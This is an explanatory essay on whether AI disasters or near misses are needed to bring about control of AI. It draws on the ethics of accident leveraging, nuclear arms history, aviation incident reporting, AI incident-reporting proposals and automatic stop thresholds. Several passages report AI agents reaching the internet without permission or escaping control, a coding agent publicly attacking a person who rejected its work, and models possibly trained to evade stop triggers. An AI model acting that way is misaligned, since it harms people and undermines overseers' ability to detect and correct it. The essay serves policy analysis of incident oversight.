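One objection is that the argument compares only first failures, when it should compare total harm. Cappelen and colleagues illustrate this with a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. If the police can save only the village, they should obviously do so, even though the first successful attack will then be much larger. The reply is that AI may be different, because later disasters are not certain and an early one might make them less likely.

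The argument works best if an early failure stops or slows development. A climber with a broken ankle goes home, but an AI company may repair the fault and continue from where it was. Cappelen and colleagues also reply that if their argument holds for one climb, it holds for every climb. That would be more convincing if each climb started from the ground, but after a failure, AI companies still have most of what they have learned about building powerful systems.

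A second invented example separates the possibilities. AI passes through power 3, 5 and 8, with a 50% chance of failing at each level, and harm is again the square of power. Safety work might fix only the fault at power 3, or its lessons might carry over and cut the chance of failure to 25% at every level. The table gives the expected total harm:

| | A failure ends development | Development continues after a failure |
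|---|---|---|
| No safety work | 18.75 | 49 |
| Safety work prevents only the failure at power 3 | 28.5 | 44.5 |
| Lessons carry over to every level | 15.9 | 24.5 |

The top-left figure, for example, is 0.5 × 9 + 0.25 × 25 + 0.125 × 64. Safety work increases the harm only if a failure would have ended development and the lessons do not carry over. The case against safety work in this example therefore depends on a strong version of the sufficiency claim, that even a fairly small disaster brings lasting controls. There is little support for this in the history of disasters. OpenAI's pauses after the Hugging Face attack lasted only weeks, though deaths might have led to a longer stop.

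It is less clear how well lessons carry over to stronger systems. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models safety research as knowledge that keeps protecting later, stronger systems. The model sums the danger over time into a total hazard, *H*, and the chance of an irreversible loss of control is 1 − e^(−*H*). In an example the paper borrows, that chance is 75% during a period of full-speed development, so *H* is about 1.39. If research halved the hazard throughout that period, the chance would fall to 50%. But nobody has measured how much protection a month of research provides.

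Some lessons probably last longer than others. Cutting off internet access during training should help with many future models. Reading a model's written reasoning may help less, since the UK AI Security Institute has found that advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning.

### Accidents as a route to a ban

A related argument holds even if failure is not certain. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) describes four ways humanity might survive AI. Scientific progress might stall, governments might ban dangerous research, powerful AI might have no reason to destroy people, or people might reliably detect and disable any system that had such a reason.

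They worry that preventing accidents makes a ban less likely. In their example, a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody halts AI development, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity.

The thalidomide case is a partial counterexample. Congress passed a stricter drug law even though the FDA had kept thalidomide off the American market, but lawmakers had already seen the disaster in Europe.

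In the framework of *AI Survival Stories*, if each of the four routes to survival has a 50% chance of working when the previous ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. If preventing accidents lowered the chance of a ban from 50% to 30%, the chance of destruction would rise to 8.75%. The same work could offset this rise by making people better at detecting and disabling dangerous systems, but the chance of that route working would have to increase from 50% to about 64%. Nobody knows either effect well enough to say which is larger.

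The philosophers recommend *accident leveraging*, which means working to turn an accident or near-accident into a ban on dangerous research. They expect this to work best when the accident is large, AI clearly caused it, and no simple adjustment would have avoided it. They do not conclude that people should let any particular accident happen, because preventing one spares the victims and may hardly change the chance of a ban.

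Sterri and Skjelbred agree that humanity may need a long-lasting ban on advanced AI research, but doubt that a suitable accident would come in time. They propose using anger about lost jobs instead. Mass unemployment is harder to dismiss as a bug, and labour movements can reach far more people than AI safety groups.

Gradual job losses might not unite workers, so supporters of their plan might have to encourage rapid automation and oppose policies that would reduce the harm to workers, such as a basic income. Sterri and Skjelbred acknowledge that this could bring authoritarian governments to power, raise the risk of war, and increase the number of skilled people willing to misuse AI. The plan might also fail if the public found out about it, because workers would have little reason to trust a movement that had helped eliminate their jobs.

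Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne raise other doubts in their response. Labour unrest has usually delayed the use of machines without leading to a permanent ban, although New Jersey still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol. Discontented American workers have little influence over Chinese policy. The more an economy depends on AI, the harder AI becomes to remove. These objections make unemployment look no more reliable than accidents as a route to a worldwide ban.

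### Is it ever right to allow, welcome or exploit an accident?

Suppose an engineer discovers that an AI system running a city's waterworks will occasionally add a dangerous amount of chlorine, while a strict AI bill is stuck in the legislature. She would *allow* the accident if she kept quiet so that a poisoning would revive the bill. If she reported the fault but the city ignored her and people fell ill, she might *welcome* the accident because the bill could now pass. She would *exploit* it if she took her evidence to legislators that week and urged them to vote.

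Allowing the accident is the hardest to defend, though a simple calculation seems to favour it. Suppose an accident would kill 10,000 people, and a ban would cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills eight billion by ten percentage points. The accident would then save more lives than it took, on average, if it raised the chance of a ban by just over 0.001 percentage points. That reasoning would justify allowing almost any accident, which is a good reason to distrust it. The 10,000 people would die whether or not a ban followed, and nobody can estimate such a small effect on the chance of a ban or be sure that it goes in the right direction. An accident might instead lead a government to build stronger AI faster.

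Another objection doesn't depend on the numbers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, a reason good enough to justify causing harm as a side effect may not be good enough to justify causing it as a means to the same end. The silent engineer's plan fails unless people fall ill. Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, argues that such choices treat the victim as available for one's own purposes. By contrast, an engineer who has time to repair only one of two faults, and repairs the worse one, foresees harm from the other, but her plan doesn't depend on it. Even then, on the philosopher Michael Walzer's view, she should accept some burden or risk to herself to keep that harm small.

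Sterri and Skjelbred raise a similar moral objection to accident leveraging. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that they do not support causing accidents or, in the morally relevant sense, allowing them. Everyone allows accidents in a loose sense, because nobody does everything possible to prevent them. They think a person is responsible for allowing an accident mainly when others would expect her to help and she knows she could have prevented it.

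This is a fair defence of a campaigner who drafts treaties instead of testing models. It fits less well with another suggestion in the same debate. *AI Survival Stories* suggests that people who favour accident leveraging may have reason to prefer making companies liable for accidents over licensing their products beforehand, because liability is less likely to prevent accidents. There are respectable arguments for liability, but a legislator who chose it for that reason would be counting on other people being harmed.

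The practical danger of hoping for an accident is that people may put less effort into preventing it. The hope harms nobody by itself, but *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry*, by a campaigner against dangerous AI, calls it callous to hope for disasters that would make campaigners' work easier. People can be glad that the thalidomide scandal led to better drug laws and still wish it had never happened.

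Exploiting an accident is much easier to justify, because the harm has already happened and better rules may prevent more of it. Senator Kefauver, for example, used the thalidomide disaster to revive his drug bill. *Preparing for a Warning Shot* argues that planning for such moments, especially ambiguous ones, is valuable work that almost nobody is doing. Exploiting an accident still requires honesty about its cause. *AI Survival Stories* mentions that people who want a ban might fake an accident, but if anyone exposed the fraud, the public would be less likely to believe the next real warning.

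Trying to prevent an accident also helps people exploit it more effectively if it happens anyway. As Sterri and Skjelbred point out, people who did nothing to stop an accident will struggle to use it convincingly. The engineer who reported the chlorine fault will be a far better witness than the one who kept quiet.

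## Can argument and near misses do the work of a disaster?

One campaigner against dangerous AI argued in 2026 that governments could act on warnings that hurt no one, in which case nobody would have to exploit an accident. Concern about AI has grown for more than fifteen years, and very quickly since the start of 2026, without any mass harm. Many people have not been paying attention, so anything that makes them notice can help, from small incidents like the Hugging Face attack to public statements like "Pacing the Frontier". Job losses could turn voters against AI even if no system ever escaped control. Outrage doesn't require deaths, since people often get angry about much smaller problems.

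These observations come largely from personal experience, and concern can grow without leading to control. The campaigner's more original argument is that past disasters are a poor comparison for AI. A poisonous medicine endangered few senators in 1937, so the Senate could wait until the public demanded a law. An AI system that escaped control could kill politicians along with everyone else, perhaps with no smaller disaster beforehand. Politicians who understood this would prepare for the danger in advance, as governments prepare for war before anyone attacks.

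This gives politicians a strong motive to act, but only if they believe the danger is real. A reader replied that most people's beliefs are emotional. People change their minds after something vivid happens, but find it hard to learn from history and harder still to learn from abstract predictions. The reader didn't conclude that people have to die, because detailed scenarios, films or even a video game might be vivid enough.

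The American network ABC tried something similar in 1983 with *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on Kansas that about 100 million people watched. President Reagan saw it early and wrote in his diary that it left him greatly depressed. Four years later he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that eliminated a class of missiles. But surveys found only modest changes in viewers' opinions, and Reagan had disliked nuclear weapons for years, so it is hard to say how much the film contributed.

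### Governments understood the atomic bomb and built it

The campaigner's best historical comparison is with nuclear weapons, because governments understood how destructive they would be before anyone exploded one. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that uranium might be used to make extremely powerful bombs. The next spring, two refugee physicists in Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, calculated that a bomb might need only a small amount of the right kind of uranium. The American and British governments took the physicists seriously more than five years before the first test in July 1945.

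They responded by building the bomb because they feared that Germany would get one first. The United States continued even after learning that Germany was far from having one.

After World War II, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. In June 1946 the American representative, Bernard Baruch, proposed that an international authority own or manage every dangerous stage of nuclear work, starting with the uranium mines, and inspect everything else. No country would be able to veto the punishment of violators, and the United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. Five days later the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries ban and destroy the bombs first and settle the inspections afterwards.

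The main problem was whether inspection or disarmament would come first, though the campaigner describes this as a disagreement over details. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory to inspectors while only the Americans had the bomb. Gromyko's would have required the Americans to disarm with no way to check whether the Soviet Union was building its own bomb, which it was. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

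By the time of those talks, the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki had killed more than 100,000 people. Governments understood the danger clearly and had seen a disaster, but they still couldn't agree on control. This counts as much against the claim that a disaster is enough to make societies keep control as it does against relying on argument.

A near miss led to somewhat more control than argument had. In October 1962, the Cuban missile crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. Within a year, they had set up a direct line between their leaders and agreed with Britain to stop testing nuclear weapons above ground and under water. The crisis was not the only cause, because public anger about radioactive fallout had been building since the 1950s. But it supports the idea that leaders act when they feel personally in danger. The measures they chose required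 little sacrifice, though, and their combined arsenal kept growing for another two decades.

AI may differ from the bomb in a way that helps campaigners. A nuclear weapon stays under its owner's control, so a government can believe that having one makes it safer. An AI system that nobody can control would be as dangerous to the country that built it as to any rival, and a government that believed this would have little reason to race. But a government that trusted its own engineers to keep control would have much the same reason to race as Britain and the United States had in 1940. Persuading leaders that AI is powerful could therefore make them want it sooner, unless they also believed that their own country might lose control of it.

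### How pilots came to report their mistakes

Near misses are a more promising substitute for disasters when some institution has the job of learning from them. The best-known example is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for American aviation.

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport near Washington in cloud. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountain. All 92 people on board died. Investigators found that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain.

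The United pilots had reported the confusing chart to their company's new anonymous reporting programme. United warned its other pilots, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also heard about the problem. But according to NASA's *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996), there was no accepted way to get such a warning quickly to the rest of the industry, so TWA's crews didn't know.

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* traces the idea of a national reporting system to congressional hearings in 1958. From 1968 the FAA promised not to punish pilots who reported near collisions in the air, because it wanted enough data to help prevent collisions. It ended the promise at the close of 1971, when it thought it had enough data because later reports had only confirmed what the first year's had shown, according to Get the Flick's *FAA History Lesson* (2007), which draws on the agency's own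 chronology.

Five months after the crash, the FAA launched a broader reporting programme, but pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. Reynard explains in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that the FAA therefore asked NASA, which cannot punish pilots, to collect the reports. NASA began doing so in April 1976.

Suppose a pilot misreads a chart and descends too early, but lands safely. She has ten days to send NASA a report. Analysts read it and may phone her for details. They then remove anything that could identify her and send back the part of the form with her name on it, stamped with the date. NASA keeps no copy of that part.

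The pilot now has two protections, set out in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). The FAA may not use her report against her. If it learns about the mistake in another way, such as from radar, it can still find that she broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence. This second protection doesn't apply if she broke the rule deliberately, showed that she wasn't competent to fly, or had another violation in the previous five years. Neither protection covers crimes or accidents, and NASA passes reports of them to investigators with the names still attached.

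The FAA narrowed the protection from punishment in 1979, after a dispute over whether it was too generous. Reynard, who directed the system from 1980 to 1996, thought the broader protection would eventually have destroyed the programme. He also thought such a system might survive without any protection from punishment, but not without the promise that nobody would use a report against the person who sent it.

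### Does the reporting system make flying safer?

The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days and now generally receives more than 10,000, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). Its staff had sent more than 8,150 safety alerts by April 2026, many of which lead to small repairs. After one alert, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge and move a painted "X" that pilots might not see in bad weather. Reports also contributed to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from doing anything unrelated to flying the aircraft at critical moments such as landing.

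It is much harder to tell how many lives this has saved. NASA claimed in its 1996 newsletter that the system had saved lives "without any doubt", but conceded in its 2026 one that the number of accidents prevented is unknowable. Flying has become far safer since 1976, but airlines also have better engines and training, as well as devices that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground. The FAA began requiring those devices on airliners after the same TWA crash. NASA also cannot fix a hazard itself, so an alert helps only if an airport, airline or regulator acts on it.

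Research suggests that organisations learn less from near misses than they could. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) examined American airlines from 1990 to 2007. The airlines became safer after accidents, including those of other airlines, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after other near misses. Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* explains that airlines learned from a near miss when it fell into a recognised category already known to have caused accidents.

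A near miss can also be hard to interpret. According to Georgetown University, a month of surveillance at four airports counted how often aircraft on the ground came within three seconds of a possible collision. Atlanta had 21 cases and Memphis had 5, but Atlanta had far more traffic. Relative to the number of times aircraft came near one another, the rate at Memphis was almost four times as high. The rate doesn't settle which airport was more dangerous either, because skilled controllers may be able to keep aircraft closer together without a collision.

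No escape by an AI agent has killed anyone yet, so these escapes are the kind of near miss that airlines tended to ignore. In May 2026, OpenAI's staff saw agents going online without permission and didn't recognise how serious it was.

The reporting system partly supports the claim that a disaster is necessary, because the United States set up a national system only after a crash killed 92 people. But United had started its own programme before the crash, and the FAA had already tried a narrower one. Once the national system existed, it could deal with new hazards without waiting for another crash. Other industries, including American railways, have since copied it, and AI companies could do the same without a disaster of their own.

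Some of its features would be hard to copy. Removing a pilot's name hides her among thousands of others, but only a few companies build the most advanced AI, so the details of an incident might be enough to identify the company. Pilots also have an unusually strong reason to report hazards, because they might die in the next crash, while AI companies may mainly see how admitting a failure could hurt them. To try to change this, the White House task force asked agencies to limit liability for companies that report serious incidents, much like the FAA's promise to pilots. This would work better if a body with no power to punish received the reports, and if individual employees could send them too.

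### Three proposals for AI incidents

A reporting system needs a rule for deciding what to report. In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes that companies write most of this rule themselves. Before releasing an advanced model, a company would have to write a "national security case", a structured argument, backed by test results, that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. Any event that weakens a claim in the case would count as an incident, even if nobody was hurt.

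For example, a company might claim that its model cannot help someone without specialist skills attack an electricity substation. If the company then finds the model coaching a user through such an attack, the claim is wrong and the company has an incident to report, even if the attack fails. Nuclear operators already have to report some safety failures even when no accident follows. In 2024 an American utility had to notify the regulator because a backup containment structure had been out of service for eight hours, although there was no sign of a meltdown.

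Ortega's regime has three phases. The first is writing the case. In the second, the company tells a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, and the agency coordinates an emergency response if one is needed. In the third, the agency investigates the cause, with access to the model and the company's documents, and can require every relevant company to fix the same weakness. This last power was missing in 1974, when only United's pilots learned from United's near miss.

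The proposal gives companies a reason to claim as little as possible, since a company that claims less will have fewer incidents to report. Ortega suggests that the government could review each case and insist on some broad claims. The proposal also applies only once a company releases a model to the public, so it would not have covered the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Ortega notes that companies could in principle write similar cases for models they use only internally.

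Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, ask which incidents should get an international response. They built a sequence of eight tests and applied it to ten real or alleged incidents. The tests can lead to international coordination, an alert that shares information or offers support, or no international response. They call for coordination, even if nobody has been harmed, when a model helps with a weapon of mass destruction, someone steals a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), or a developer loses control of a system. The method also combines small incidents that have the same cause, so thousands of minor harms can add up to a serious one.

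Five of the ten incidents reached the highest level, two led to an alert, and the method discarded three. A near miss caused one of the alerts. Security researchers found an exposed database belonging to a platform for AI agents and got into it in under three minutes. It held 1.5 million access tokens, which attackers could have used to do far more damage than anyone did. The other alert was for a coding agent that researched and publicly attacked a volunteer who had rejected its work. Gomez and colleagues classed this case under loss of control, but it did not trigger the rule for a developer losing control. This suggests the rule needs a more exact definition.

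Gomez and colleagues' criticism of existing law is more convincing than their test, because they designed the method, chose the incidents and judged the results. They point out that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 mostly require companies to report incidents only after harm has happened. Under SB 53, for example, a company must report the theft of a model's weights only if it leads to death, injury or property damage, but the company may never find out what the thief did with the weights. They also found no binding AI framework that requires companies to report near misses.

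Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, track kinds of AI incident over time, as health agencies track diseases. A harm may have no recorded cases, be rare, be spreading rapidly, or be common and uncontrolled. If countermeasures work, it becomes common but contained, and then rare again. Regulators might only monitor a rare harm, but they would investigate, demand reports or order audits once cases were increasing faster than use of the technology.

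Abraham and colleagues found that a formula could not reliably identify these phases. They compared press-based records of self-driving car incidents with the collision reports that California requires. The two sources indicated the same phase in only 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance. They therefore want panels of experts to identify the phases, using the data as one input.

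They also show that a correct diagnosis is useless if nobody can act on it. After one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, the company suspended its tests at once. But no company could recall the AI software used to make fake images and videos, because thousands of people already had copies. The fakes became a persistent problem in 2022, by their estimate, and remained one for the next 43 months.

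| | What counts | What it triggers | Would it have caught the agents' message board in May 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ortega | Any event that weakens a company's safety claim | Notice within 24 hours, then containment, investigation and compulsory fixes | No, unless it covered unreleased models |
| Gomez and colleagues | An event that passes set tests, some of which need no harm | International coordination or an alert | Probably, if OpenAI had reported it |
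| Abraham and colleagues | A change in how often a kind of harm occurs | Closer monitoring, investigations or audits | Only as one case among many |

Public-health monitoring suits frequent harms such as fraud, but it is a poor defence against a rare catastrophe because society might not recover from the first case. Ortega's rule suits rare catastrophes better because a single event is enough to trigger it. All three proposals depend on the company noticing what its system did and recognising that it matters.

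### Agreeing on thresholds in advance

A threshold agreed in advance can make a minor event trigger action without any public alarm. Under the World Health Organization's rules, a country must notify the organisation of even a single case of smallpox. Officials don't have to judge whether one case is serious enough to report, because governments have already decided that it is. With a similar threshold, an AI incident could trigger action without meeting the eight criteria for a successful warning.

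Some thresholds trigger action without anyone having to argue for it at the time. American stock exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes if the main share index falls 7% in a day, which happened four times in March 2020. The exchanges first adopted such rules after the 1987 crash, so this is another case in which a disaster produced a system that could then respond to smaller events.

A law on AI could work similarly. It could require a company to stop a training run for two days and let an outside inspector examine the records whenever an agent reaches the internet without permission during training. Under that rule, the event in May would have stopped OpenAI's work about seven weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Staff would only have needed to see that an agent was online without permission, even if they didn't understand what the message board meant.

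Legislators could also write stronger powers into law now, to take effect only if a particular event happens. Someone who says that AI will never copy itself to another company's computers loses little by voting for a law that applies only if it does. Naming the event in the law also answers Gwern's complaint that people promise to worry after a warning shot but don't say what event would convince them.

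The first response to an alarm has to be short, because many alarms will be false. In an invented example, companies have 100 unusual events a year, and two of them are early signs of something serious. A threshold that catches 90% of the serious events and wrongly catches 5% of the others will go off about 6.7 times a year, and only about one alarm in four will be real. If each alarm stopped work for two weeks, companies would lose about 13 weeks a year and would lobby hard to abolish the rule. A two-day stop would reduce the loss to about 13 days, and inspectors could extend it when they found a real problem.

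### Why governments might ignore their own thresholds

In 1997, European Union governments agreed on a procedure that could lead to fines for euro countries with budget deficits above 3% of national income. France and Germany both exceeded the limit, but in November 2003 the EU's finance ministers, who had to approve each step, suspended the procedure against them. The threshold was clear and nobody disputed the figures, but the two countries were too powerful for the others to punish.

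The United States would be in a similar position under an international agreement on AI, since it hosts many of the leading companies. Even under a US law, a president who feared falling behind China could decide that an incident didn't count, or tell officials not to enforce the law. A company can rewrite a threshold it set for itself, as Anthropic did when it weakened its promise to pause training.

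AI thresholds will also be easier to dispute than a budget deficit, because AI companies hold most of the evidence and terms like "loss of control" are vague. A company that knows what triggers a stop might train its models to avoid that behaviour without removing the cause.

Careful drafting can make a threshold harder to ignore. The threshold should depend on something an outsider can check, such as whether an agent connected to the internet, rather than on whether the agent was dangerous. An independent body should decide whether an event has crossed it. Crossing the threshold should trigger a stop automatically, so that a government that wants to cancel the stop must do so openly and explain why. A determined government could still cancel every stop, but the public would know that the threshold had been crossed.
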